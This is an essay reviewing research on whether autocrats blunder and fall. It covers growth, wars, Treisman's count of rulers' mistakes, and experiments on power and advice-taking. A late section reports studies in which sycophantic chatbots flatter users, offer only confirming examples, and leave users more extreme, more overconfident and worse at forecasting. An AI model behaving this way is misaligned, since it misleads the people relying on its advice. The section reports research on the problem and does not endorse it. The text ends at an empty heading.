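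The productivity results fit the theory of incompetence best. Personalist regimes got less output from the same workers and machines than institutionalised ones did, as one would expect if rulers waste money on badly chosen projects. But riots and corruption could have the same effect. The inflation results are evidence against the theory, because personalist regimes were no more likely than institutionalised ones to suffer an inflation crisis or hyperinflation. Runaway inflation is one of the clearest policy errors in economics, so incompetent rulers should have suffered it more often.

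The growth penalty under personalist rulers looks more like a steady drag than a series of self-inflicted catastrophes, and a ruler can live with slower growth for a long time. Blattman and his co-authors dropped every year in which an economy grew or shrank by 30% or more, which removed only 21 of 5,869 observations and barely changed the estimate. That test doesn't exclude every catastrophe, though, because a famine or a lost war can do terrible harm with a smaller fall in output.

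### Good and bad autocrats

Average growth rates also don't show how much autocracies differ from one another. Knutsen calculated growth over whole decades since 1790 and found a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points a year for autocracies and 2.1 for democracies. In the worst 5% of autocratic decades, output per head fell by at least 2.7% a year, or about a quarter over the decade. The equivalent figure for democracies was 0.5% a year.

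This spread may have causes other than rulers. A poor country that depends on one export will have large swings in growth under any ruler, and when Knutsen compared each country only with itself over time, the link between autocracy and erratic growth weakened. A bad economy can also help bring a dictator to power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good, so a new dictator often inherits a bad economy.

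Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is the likely reason. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken had enough data on 57 of 77 such leaders, and compared periods of three to seven years before and after each death. Growth changed far more than normal after these deaths, and the effect seemed strongest in autocracies where the leader had faced few constraints.

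*Leader Value Added* estimates that leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If those effects follow a bell curve, as Jones and Olken assumed, about one leader in six lowers his country's annual growth by more than 1.5 points compared with an average leader, and another one in six raises it by more than that. The estimate covers leaders of all kinds and doesn't identify which ones did well.

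A 2004 draft of Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* also reported that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died, but their main test can only show that growth changed, not whether it rose or fell. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined whether autocrats help or harm growth, using data on leaders in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010.

The study compared growth under each leader with the average for all countries and years, and counted how many autocrats differed from it by more than luck would normally explain. If leaders made no difference, about 2.5% would still show unusually high growth and 2.5% unusually low growth. Of 661 autocrats, 3.3% had unusually high growth, which is close enough to 2.5% to be chance, but 6.8% had unusually low growth. That is about 22 autocrats with high growth and 45 with low growth, where luck alone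 would produce 16 or 17 of each.

This method attributes to a leader everything that happens to the economy while he is in office, so a ruler could count as bad because his country had always grown slowly. Rizio and Skali therefore also compared growth just before and just after leaders took power. Growth fell when the bad autocrats arrived but did not rise when the good ones did, which suggests that the good ones had mostly inherited a boom. Some apparent fall is likely when leaders are chosen for their bad results, but choosing leaders for their good results should likewise have produced an apparent rise.

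These results reflect poorly on autocrats, but the test detected no effect on growth for nine in ten of them, some of whom were in office too briefly to have one. Among the 189 who ruled for more than ten years, 5.8%, or about eleven, appeared unusually bad for growth. Rizio and Skali classified autocrats by how undemocratic their countries were, not by whether a party or army could restrain them, so the study doesn't directly test whether unchecked rulers do worse. Autocrats who appeared unusually bad for growth were most common in regimes just short of democracy, at 9.9%.

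Some rulers may have done badly because they didn't care. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (2025) infers governments' priorities from the results they achieved between 1960 and 2019, and concludes that democracies showed more concern for the long term on average. But results are a poor guide to motives, because a selfish ruler and an incompetent one can produce the same results. Rizio and Skali's example of a disastrous autocrat is Mobutu, under whom Zaire's average income fell by more than half while he amassed a fortune of around five billion dollars. He stayed in power for 32 years, so much of what he did may not have been a mistake by Treisman's definition.

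### Checking dictators' figures from space

Also, the growth figures for an autocracy usually come from its own government, which has reasons to exaggerate them and few critics who could expose the exaggeration.

The economist Luis Martínez checked reported growth against satellite photographs of the earth at night. As an economy grows, people light more homes, streets and factories, and a statistics office can't fake the images. Light is a rough guide to output, because some industries use little of it and countries light their streets differently. So Martínez compared how much reported growth went with a given increase in light under different regimes. If 10% more light goes with 2% more reported output in democracies but 3% more in autocracies, the extra percentage point is probably invented. He found that reported output did rise faster with light in more authoritarian countries.

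The effect of false figures on the growth comparisons depends on which governments exaggerate most. If every autocracy overstated its growth by a third and democracies reported theirs honestly, the true averages would be 2.4% for democracies, 1.73% for institutionalised autocracies and 1.03% for personalist ones. Institutionalised autocracies would no longer match democracies, and the gap between the two kinds of autocracy would shrink from 0.94 to 0.70 percentage points. False figures therefore cast more doubt on the claim that institutionalised autocracies grow as fast as democracies than on the claim that personalist autocracies grow more slowly than institutionalised ones.

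The growth penalty for personalist rule is larger than reported figures suggest if personalist rulers exaggerate growth more than other autocrats do, and smaller if they exaggerate it less. Blattman and colleagues tested this with Martínez's method and found no consistent evidence that personalist regimes underreport their growth, which would have created a false penalty. But the test is too imprecise to rule out, for example, that personalist rulers overstate growth by a fifth more than other autocrats do.

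### Starting wars and losing them

War should be a better test of a ruler's judgement than growth, since he decides when to attack and usually learns within a few years whether he was right. The political scientist Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether other members of the elite could restrain the leader. According to Koning's summary of Weeks's 2014 study, which covered wars between states from 1921 to 2007, personalist dictators started wars more often than other leaders and lost between 56% and 73% of the wars they started. Democracies and autocracies with a restraining elite lost between 26% and 28%.

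The difference is large, but wars between states are rare. If a group of rulers started only fifteen, judging the outcome of one war differently would change the group's rate by nearly seven percentage points. Historians do disagree about such judgments. Saddam considered the 1991 Gulf War a modest success, and his war with Iran ended close to where it had begun.

Weeks gives several reasons why personalist dictators might lose so often. Sycophants surround them, they cut themselves off from good information, they face little punishment from other elites, and they tend to favour violence, which often brought them to power. The last two could lead to defeat even if a dictator were well informed.

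Suppose two leaders both judge their chances of winning perfectly, but the cautious one attacks only when his chance is about 73%, while the reckless one attacks at 40%. The cautious leader would lose about 27% of his wars and the reckless one 60%, which are roughly the loss rates Weeks found.

Weak armies, which the loyalty-competence trade-off predicts, may also help explain the defeats, but they can't account for them alone. A ruler who knew his army was weak could choose not to go to war, so one who went to war with a weak army must have either overestimated it or not minded the risk.

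Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) is the most direct test of whether badly informed leaders blunder into conflicts, because it examines how information reached them before they decided to fight. That evidence is needed to tell ignorance from recklessness. Jost distinguishes three ways of organising the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In an integrated system, they take part in the leader's decisions and can see and challenge each other's claims. In a siloed system, each reports to the leader without knowing what the others have told him. In a fragmented system, the leader largely shuts them out, as Saddam did before he invaded Kuwait.

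Jost uses a cross-national data set and histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to argue that leaders miscalculate least in integrated systems, where agencies share information and take part in decisions. In such a system, an agency that slants its reports to please the leader has to expect a rival to expose it. But these agencies are also better placed to punish the leader, so a leader who feels insecure may prefer to keep them apart and accept worse advice. The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model picks a less able adviser for much the same reason.

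Democracies can make the same mistake, since an elected leader may also distrust his generals. Jost's work therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about tyrants: leaders of any kind judge wars badly when they keep their officials from checking one another, and a ruler with no party or army to restrain him is freer to do that. It is hard to be sure whether the lack of checks leads to the bad decision or follows from it, because leaders choose how to organise their advisers, and one who has already decided to attack has a reason to end meetings where somebody might object.

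## Statistics on whether failure removes rulers

The **fall rate** is the chance that a self-inflicted catastrophe ends the regime. It is hard to measure because researchers must first decide which disasters were the ruler's fault. Some start with autocracies that ended and look back for mistakes. Others start with a failure, such as a lost war, and check whether the ruler stayed in power.

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, took the first approach. He studied moves towards democracy between 1800 and 2015 to find out whether the rulers had intended them. He suspected that most rulers had been trying to prevent democracy and had failed through their own mistakes. Several influential theories hold instead that rulers share power on purpose, for example to prevent a revolution or to persuade citizens to fight in a war. King Frederick VII of Denmark did so when he accepted constitutional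 monarchy in 1848.

### How Treisman counted mistakes

Scholars disagree about what counts as democratisation, so Treisman used eight definitions. Two count any large move towards democracy, such as a rise of at least six points within three years on Polity, a 21-point democracy scale. Three count only countries that cross a threshold, such as holding free elections in which at least half of all men can vote. The other three require both.

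These definitions produced 316 episodes, and Treisman dropped 46 that matched no identifiable democratic reform. In the *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020), he explains that Chile crossed one threshold in 1909 only because enough men had learned to read and so qualified to vote.

Some of the remaining 270 episodes hardly ended a tyranny. Uganda in 1980, for example, counts as a democratisation under three of the definitions, although tyranny continued under Milton Obote. But mistakes were about as common when Treisman looked only at democratisations that were never reversed.

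Treisman counted a choice as a mistake if the ruler had an option with better actual odds, whatever the ruler believed at the time. A ruler who reasons perfectly from false reports can therefore still make a mistake. For each episode, Treisman wrote a summary of events, using more than 2,000 sources in all, including histories, newspapers, diaries and diplomatic cables. He then rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that a mistake had occurred and helped bring about democracy. His main results count only the mistakes he rated "probably" or "very probably".

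In some cases the evidence of a mistake is plain. Mikhail Gorbachev listed five when an interviewer asked him in 2011 whether he had made any as Soviet leader. In other cases somebody had suggested a better course at the time, as Thiers did to Louis Philippe. Treisman also rejected about 7% of the possible mistakes because the ruler could have avoided them only if much of earlier history had been different.

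To check his judgement, Treisman asked a research assistant to classify 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing his summaries or results. Both blamed mistakes in the same 12 episodes. They disagreed about one of the other two, which Treisman thought the ruler could not have prevented and the assistant thought the ruler had chosen. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because two people who each picked 12 of the 14 at random would agree on whether mistakes were to blame in ten or eleven episodes on average. Both also knew that all these rulers had failed.

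### How often mistakes contributed

Rulers' mistakes contributed to 74% of democratisations on average, with a range of 67% to 85% depending on the definition. Another 23% were deliberate, including reforms under foreign occupation or international pressure. In the remaining 3%, someone overthrew a ruler who had made no clear mistake.

Half of the episodes involved two or more mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on any single judgement about a ruler. When Treisman left out mistakes made more than three years before the regime began to change, the average fell only to 71%. It rose to 81% in the cases with the best sources.

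A more serious problem is that anyone who looked hard enough might be able to find a mistake in almost any fallen ruler's record. Treisman's list of mistakes includes both making concessions and refusing them, and both using violence and failing to use it. A ruler who faces a protest has to do one or the other, and if he falls, his choice is likely to look wrong. Treisman counts a choice as a mistake only if a better option was available, but this is often hard to establish. For instance, he writes that a little more surveillance could have prevented some coups, but the plotters might have been more careful if they had known the police were watching.

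### The ten mistakes

Treisman sorted the mistakes into ten kinds. The shares in the table add up to more than 74% because many rulers made several.

| Mistake | Average share of democratisations | Range across definitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | 26% | 19–30% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay gave disloyal officers new posts but let them keep command of troops |
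| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | 19–27% | In Guatemala in 1944, government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than people had cast |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% | 16–29% | The shooting of several students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
| Domestic policy failure | 18% | 15–23% | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti televised his wife's opulent ball to a hungry country |
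| Foreign policy failure | 17% | 14–25% | The Greek colonels provoked Turkey over Cyprus in 1974 |
| Dividing the regime's civilian supporters | 15% | 12–22% | Juan Perón of Argentina picked a fight with the Catholic Church in 1955 |
| Refusing concessions that would have weakened the opposition | 13% | 9–15% | Moussa Traoré of Mali refused to make even promises that he could have taken back later |
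| Failing to repress or watch opponents | 12% | 10–15% | Some rulers went on holiday as unrest spread |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | 8–12% | Gorbachev meant to reinvigorate the Communist Party, but his reforms led to conflicts he couldn't manage |
| Handing power to a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | 7–12% | Francisco Franco of Spain chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor |

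The catastrophes usually cited in the case against tyrants, such as famines, economic collapses and lost wars, fall under domestic or foreign policy failure. Together, these two categories contributed to at most 35% of democratisations on average, and that assumes no episode involved both. Many of the failures were too small to count as catastrophes. Duvalier's broadcast, for example, started riots but ruined only him and his family. So a self-inflicted catastrophe probably contributed to fewer than a third of democratisations.

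More often, the ruler misjudged people whose support or fear he needed. Stroessner's colleagues were already furious that he was grooming his son to succeed him, and they overthrew him soon after he moved the disloyal officers. In 1903 young Serbian officers murdered King Aleksandar Obrenović, whose marriage to a woman of bad reputation they considered a dishonour. Neither ruler had starved his country or lost a war. A ruler with automated weapons might not need armed men to obey him, as these two did.

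The elections fit the dictator's dilemma best, because rulers lost them after misjudging their popularity. President Daniel Ortega was writing his acceptance speech on the night he lost Nicaragua's 1990 election, because a series of polls had given him a huge lead. Augusto Pinochet's advisers were so confident before Chile's 1988 plebiscite, which he also lost, that they tried to make fraud impossible. They had watched Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines disgrace himself by rigging an election in 1986, and thought an honest count would be their best defence.

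Between 1828 and 1926, rulers' most common mistakes were blunders in foreign policy (often through recklessness), blunders in domestic policy and refusing to conciliate opponents. Since 1963 they have more often alienated the army, used violence that backfired or mishandled elections. Over the same period, the share of democratisations that involved a mistake rose from 59% to 79%. Kings who lost wars may therefore be a poor guide to how a modern dictator would fall.

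### The missing survivors

Treisman acknowledges that not every mistake leads to democracy. Because he studied only countries that did democratise, he can't say how often rulers keep power despite their mistakes. His data don't include Mao's survival after the famine or Saddam's in 1991.

His list also omits some rulers who fell. It usually excludes cases in which one dictatorship replaced another, so it leaves out the Shah and Pol Pot, who both fell in 1979.

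An invented example shows why the missing cases matter. Suppose researchers divide the history of the world's autocracies into 1,000 five-year periods, 100 of which end in democracy. In 74 of those 100, the ruler had made a serious mistake, which matches Treisman's average. The table shows three worlds that fit this description and differ only in how many mistakes rulers made across all 1,000 periods. Researchers can't work out that total from the 100 democratisations alone.

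| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a serious mistake | 200 | 740 | 900 |
| Of these, how many ended in democracy | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Chance of democracy after a mistake | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Periods without a serious mistake | 800 | 260 | 100 |
| Of these, how many ended in democracy | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Chance of democracy without a mistake | 3% | 10% | 26% |

In World A, a mistake makes democracy more than ten times as likely. In World B, rulers who make mistakes do no worse than other rulers, and in World C they do better. Treisman's case histories make World C hard to believe, since he looked for evidence that each mistake had weakened the regime. But the case histories don't show whether the real world is more like World A or World B. Even in World A, nearly two-thirds of mistakes don't lead to democracy within the period.

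Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism* found that regimes that let the opposition compete seriously for power were not especially likely to lose it, although elections are among the most common fatal mistakes in Treisman's data. The paper covered 158 regimes that existed between 1975 and 2004, whether or not they democratised. When the competitive regimes did lose power, democracy was significantly more likely to follow. A study of democratisations alone would therefore contain many competitive regimes, and could make elections look more dangerous to dictators than they are.

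Treisman also did not compare the rulers who blundered with those who didn't, so he only conjectures about which rulers are most likely to blunder. He suggests that new rulers may blunder through inexperience, and long-serving ones through hubris and because the information that reaches them is filtered. He also suggests that regimes with collective leadership may examine their policies more carefully than personalist ones do.

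### Whether rulers survive lost wars

Studying wars avoids part of this problem, because historians know about the defeats that rulers survived as well as those that ruined them. But two leading studies seem to disagree about how losing a war affects a dictator.

Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* that some autocrats face punishment at home for failure abroad, while others can survive all but the most serious defeats, depending on whether other members of the elite can remove them. She calls a regime a Machine if civilians can remove a civilian leader, and a Junta if officers can remove a military one. She calls a leader nobody can remove a Boss if he is a civilian, like Stalin or Saddam, and a Strongman if he is a soldier.

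The political scientist Alexander Downes summarised her results in Reiter, Downes and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016), a set of reviews of her book. Bosses and Strongmen were far more likely than constrained leaders to remain in office after a defeat. The leaders of Juntas lost office at about the same rate as those of Machines and democracies. If she is right, the rulers most likely to start a disastrous war are also the least likely to lose office because of it.

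Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, found that war outcomes affect the survival of dictators more than that of democratic leaders, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Goemans explains in the Reiter and colleagues roundtable that a war can strengthen or weaken a leader's military power. This matters most where people replace their leaders by force, while a democratic leader can win a war and still lose the next election.

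Both findings could be true because they involve different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democratic leaders have a 35% chance of losing office soon after a victory and a 40% chance after a defeat, while personalist rulers have a 5% chance after a victory and a 20% chance after a defeat. After a defeat, the personalist ruler is half as likely as the democrat to lose office, which fits Weeks's finding. But defeat rather than victory quadruples the personalist ruler's risk and raises the democrat's only slightly, which fits the finding of Debs and Goemans.

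The answer also depends on who removes the ruler. Foreign armies, not their own subordinates, ended the rule of Amin, Pol Pot and Saddam. There is good reason to exclude such cases from a study of punishment at home, but a study of how long leaders last must include them. If invaders remove most of the personalist rulers who fall after a defeat, Weeks could find little punishment at home even though losing a war was very dangerous for these rulers.

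Finally, the two findings are about different groups of rulers. Debs and Goemans distinguish between types of non-democracy when they predict which ones go to war. But when they study survival, they compare democratic leaders with all nondemocratic ones, including the heads of juntas and ruling parties as well as personalist rulers. Weeks compares personalist rulers with constrained ones, though Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, points out that the Persian Gulf monarchies don't easily fit any of her four types.

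Downes thinks Weeks has left out a fifth type of regime, in which a civilian leads the government but the army can threaten him. He includes Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost the Six-Day War to Israel in 1967 and stayed in power until he died in 1970. Nasser's survival supports Weeks if he counts as an unconstrained ruler, but it is evidence against her if he answered to his officers, as Downes suggests. There are so few wars to study that classifying a handful of rulers differently could change the result.

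Goemans also objects that a ruler's danger changes from year to year, while Weeks's categories describe the regime as a whole. A ruler who already expects his colleagues to overthrow him may start a war because victory is his best hope of staying in power. Goemans thinks Galtieri did so because he feared the head of Argentina's navy. South American leaders had reason for such fears. Of the 121 who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38% lost it irregularly, for example in a coup, and roughly three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death.

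If Goemans is right, some rulers who fell after losing a war would have fallen anyway, so losing a war may be less dangerous to dictators than it looks. This would affect both studies unless they measured how insecure each leader was before the war.

### Economic crises

In a well-known result from *Democracy and Development*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the study measured how long countries stayed autocratic without a break, so a dictatorship that collapsed in a crisis and gave way to another dictatorship counted as having survived.

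In another invented example, 12 of every 100 autocracies fall in a year of economic crisis. Four become democracies and eight come under new dictators. In an ordinary year six fall, of which four become democracies and two come under new dictators. The crisis doubles the risk that a regime will fall, but a researcher who counts only democratisations would find four in each kind of year and conclude that the crisis made no difference.

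Geddes and her co-authors calculate that treating democratisation as a stand-in for regime collapse makes autocratic regimes seem to last twice as long as they do. Treating every change of leader as the end of a regime makes them seem to last about half as long as they do. The size of this second error varies by type of regime. About 13% of military regimes end each year, for example, but between 16% and 20% of their leaders are forced out. So a general who wrecks the economy may be replaced by another general while the junta stays in power.

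This criticism shows that an economic crisis could threaten a dictator without making democracy more likely, but not how large the threat is. Other evidence links poor growth to coups, but Mobutu stayed in power throughout Zaire's long decline. Treisman considers economic crises a possible trigger for the fall of an autocracy. He found that rulers' own errors often caused these crises, but he doesn't count the crises that rulers survived.

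Both results matter for the claim that tyrants destroy themselves. If a crisis mostly replaces one dictator with another, economic failure limits a particular tyrant's time in power but does little to limit tyranny.

### What replaces a fallen personalist ruler

When an autocratic regime falls, another autocracy often replaces it, especially after personalist rule. Treisman suggests that a country's level of development and other lasting conditions determine whether it could sustain a dictatorship, a democracy or either. This could explain why the same blunder can lead to democracy in one country and a new dictatorship in another. In his account, a serious mistake can tip a country into democracy only if both systems are possible there. If only dictatorship is possible, a mistake can at most bring in a new ruler.

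Personalist rulers also have unusually strong reasons to hold on to power after a failure. The table gives Geddes and her co-authors' figures for the share of ousted leaders who avoided exile, prison and death when their regimes fell.

| Type of regime | If another autocracy followed | If democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

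Leaders of every kind fare better after losing power if democracy follows. A party leader who has ruined the country can expect to go home safely if he allows a democratic transition, which gives him a reason to negotiate one. But nearly two-thirds of personalist leaders suffered one of the three punishments even after democratisation. Geddes and her co-authors suggest this is because such rulers leave behind no strong party or professional army to enforce a promise of immunity. They conclude that outsiders who want a personalist dictator to leave may have to offer him safe exile.

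A personalist ruler may respond to a catastrophe by fighting on where a party leader would make a deal. This lengthens the tyranny if he succeeds, but if he fails, his fall is likely to be violent, and violent collapses seldom lead to democracy.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one man shortened the lives of party-led regimes but lengthened the lives of military-led ones. One possible reason is that a junta can return to its barracks in a crisis, while a strongman has nowhere safe to go. Personal rule therefore doesn't always make an autocracy more fragile, contrary to what the claim that tyrants destroy themselves would suggest.

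Even a regime that has survived all its ruler's mistakes may struggle to survive his death. Geddes and her co-authors found that a regime was especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator died after gathering great power into his own hands.

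## Experiments on advice, power and AI

Saddam Hussein ignored accurate warnings, but we can't tell from his career whether power made him a bad listener or whether only a man who never listened could have seized power in Iraq. Experimenters can separate these explanations by making randomly chosen participants feel powerful and then giving everyone the same advice. They can also vary the adviser, as researchers have done in the last two years with flattering chatbots.

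### How power affects the use of advice

Most experiments on advice use the same task. A participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a university charges $30,000 a year, sees an adviser's guess of $38,000 and changes her guess to $32,000. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the adviser's guess, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.25. When two people are equally well informed, averaging their guesses (a weight of 0.5) usually works better, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true fee is $35,000, the average of $34,000 is closer than either original guess.

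Even without any power, people on average move less than halfway towards an adviser's view. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes this worse. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it or, in the control group, their recent meals. They rated their confidence, saw another person's estimates and revised their own. Those who wrote about having power gave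 the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 in the control group and 0.28 among those who wrote about lacking it. The participants who wrote about having power were also more confident, although their first estimates were no more accurate.

The advice in that experiment was always correct to the nearest dollar, so anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse. In another experiment, See and colleagues asked 126 students to estimate the fees at seven American universities, and gave them as advice the real guesses of earlier participants, which varied in quality. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19 and missed the true fee by $10,015 on average. The low-power group gave it a weight of 0.25 and missed by $8,748.

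See and her co-authors say power made people significantly less accurate, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if power had no effect. Their comparison with averaging is stronger evidence. The high-power group's average error was $1,542 larger than if they had averaged each guess with the adviser's, compared with $498 larger for the low-power group.

The pattern was weaker in real workplaces. See and her co-authors surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom still had full-time jobs. They had seven subordinates on average, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. The correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. It was distinguishable from zero only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person and how good a leader they thought the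 person was. Even then, someone one standard deviation higher in power scored only about an eighth of a standard deviation lower on taking advice.

Power also seems to make people overconfident when they have money at stake. *Power and overconfident decision making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) found this in five experiments, one of which assigned people to powerful or powerless roles instead of asking them to remember one. Powerful participants were overconfident and lost money. The effect disappeared when nothing drew their attention to their power, but rulers rarely go without such reminders.

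### A much larger effect, and reasons to doubt it

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used a similar writing exercise and got much stronger results. The table compares its second experiment, with 132 students, to the two experiments by See and her co-authors.

| Experiment | Weight on advice, high power | Control group | Weight on advice, low power |
|---|---|---|---|
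| See and colleagues, coins in jars | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| See and colleagues, university fees | 0.19 | none | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, coins in jars | 0.14 | none | 0.63 |

In the experiment by Tost and her co-authors, power accounted for about 35% of the variation it could have explained, compared with about 5% in the similar experiment by See's team. The first figure is surprisingly large for an effect produced by writing four or five sentences. The low-power group also gave advice a weight of 0.63, well above what people usually give even to advisers they think are good.

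Tost and her co-authors also found that powerful people often ignored experts. In their third experiment, they told some participants that the adviser had been among the top 5% of performers in an earlier session. Low-power participants completely ignored this expert in 6.7% of their judgements, and high-power participants in 56%. High-power participants ignored an average adviser about as often, in 53.3% of judgements.

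The researchers' explanation is that powerful people see experts as rivals. Among participants with an expert adviser, the high-power group scored 5.70 out of 7 on competitiveness and the low-power group 4.32. With an average adviser, the two groups barely differed. In a fourth experiment, encouraging powerful people to feel cooperative led them to give experts' advice more weight than novices' advice. If the rivalry explanation is right, Saddam may have resented his chief of staff partly because the man knew more about war than he did. But participants answered the questions about competitiveness and confidence after they had used or ignored the advice. Someone who had just overruled an expert might have claimed to be confident to justify that decision.

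The data are also in question because Harvard concluded that one of the three authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and she denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a project that academics set up when doubts about her work arose, asked 143 of her co-authors who had collected the data for 138 papers and who still had access to them, but it did not vet the replies. The project covers every paper she published with others, so being listed isn't evidence against a paper. Still, these very large effects are weak evidence until an independent team reproduces them.

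Gino was not involved in See's experiments, which found a modest effect in the same direction. But they rely on the same writing exercise, and psychologists have become wary of experiments that try to change behaviour with brief reminders. *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat a related finding about how power affects people with mixed feelings. Independent replications of the advice experiments are hard to find.

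The usual check that the exercise worked is also weaker than it looks. See and her co-authors asked participants how powerful the situation they had described made them feel. Participants who had followed the instructions and described having power would say it made them feel powerful, whether or not they felt powerful in the laboratory.

### From students to dictators

Students recalling a time they ran a school club are a poor substitute for a dictator with the power to execute his ministers. Decades of deference might affect a ruler far more than two minutes of writing affects a student. The effect might also be different in kind, because dictators live in fear of coups, and a frightened ruler, like Stalin in June 1941, may not feel powerful.

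The advisers in these experiments also differ from a dictator's. They are strangers with no reason to lie, so ignoring them is usually a mistake. A dictator's adviser may want the ruler's job, or may be repeating what he thinks the ruler believes. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler chooses a mediocre adviser he can trust, which gives him good reason not to listen closely. The experiments can therefore show that power makes people ignore honest advice, but not that dictators are wrong to ignore their courtiers.

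Other differences probably make the problem worse for a real ruler. The participants had no reputation to protect and could change an estimate without anyone noticing. See and her co-authors suggest that people who have publicly committed to a view may discount advice more, and that people who hear advice before forming one may discount it less. They tested neither idea, but both fit Mao's behaviour during the Great Leap Forward.

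At most, these experiments show that power probably adds to a tendency everyone has. Managers with seven subordinates showed very little of it, and no experiment can show how the effect grows when someone rules a whole country.

### What flattering chatbots do to their users

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its developers usually train it partly on users' approval. The main explanation for sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

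Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how sycophantic advice affects people who ask about personal conflicts. Participants received advice from either a sycophantic model or one that was less ready to take their side. The sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair the conflict. One likely reason is that it was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

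An adviser who never mentions the other side's view leaves the user to misjudge how that side will respond, whether the quarrel is with a friend or between states. But the researchers measured what people said they intended to do, and intentions formed after one conversation may not last.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how chatbots affect political opinions. People who talked briefly to an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those who talked to one that challenged them became less so. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and other good qualities. Participants preferred it and tended to see it as unbiased and the challenging one as biased. When the researchers tested one-sided facts and praise separately, they found that the facts made people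 more extreme and the praise made the conversation more enjoyable. An adviser who never praised the ruler could therefore still mislead him by choosing which facts to mention.

Questions of political opinion have no correct answer, so becoming more certain isn't necessarily an error. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University used a puzzle that does have one. In the classic version, the experimenter says the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule and asks people to discover it. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12, which also fits. The true rule is that the numbers rise, but they never discover it because they test only examples they expect to fit.

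In the Princeton version, an AI supplied examples. An ordinary chatbot, not told to flatter people, tended to offer examples that fitted the user's guess. Its users became more confident without getting closer to the rule, and they did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn at random from all those that fitted the true rule found it far more often.

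The experiment shows that people can end up certain and wrong without hearing a false statement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, quotes the study's description of sycophancy as "a bias in the selection of the data people see" and concludes that anyone who wants the truth should look elsewhere. That conclusion goes too far, because confirming examples are especially useless in the puzzle the study used.

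### Executives and other forecasters

Executives are closer to rulers than students are, because they make decisions that affect other people and have usually had some success. In 2025 José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in *Harvard Business Review* that they had asked several hundred managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and everybody could revise. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who had talked to colleagues became more cautious and did better.

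Several things besides flattery could explain this result. The chatbot may have extrapolated from the share price's past rise, and its detailed answers may have made weak evidence look impressive. Colleagues may also have restrained one another, since people don't like to look foolish in front of those they know. The forecasts concerned one famous company whose shares had risen enormously, so the same chatbot might have helped with a more ordinary question.

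AI has helped other forecasters. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people answer a set of forecasting questions with either an AI assistant or a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with the assistant were noticeably more accurate, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened in the past.

The two studies are compatible, because an AI may help people to forecast in one setting and feed their enthusiasm in another. Schoenegger's participants used an assistant that the researchers had set up for forecasting, and they used it on a range of questions. The executives had already committed to a number and were talking to a general chatbot about a popular share.

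### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

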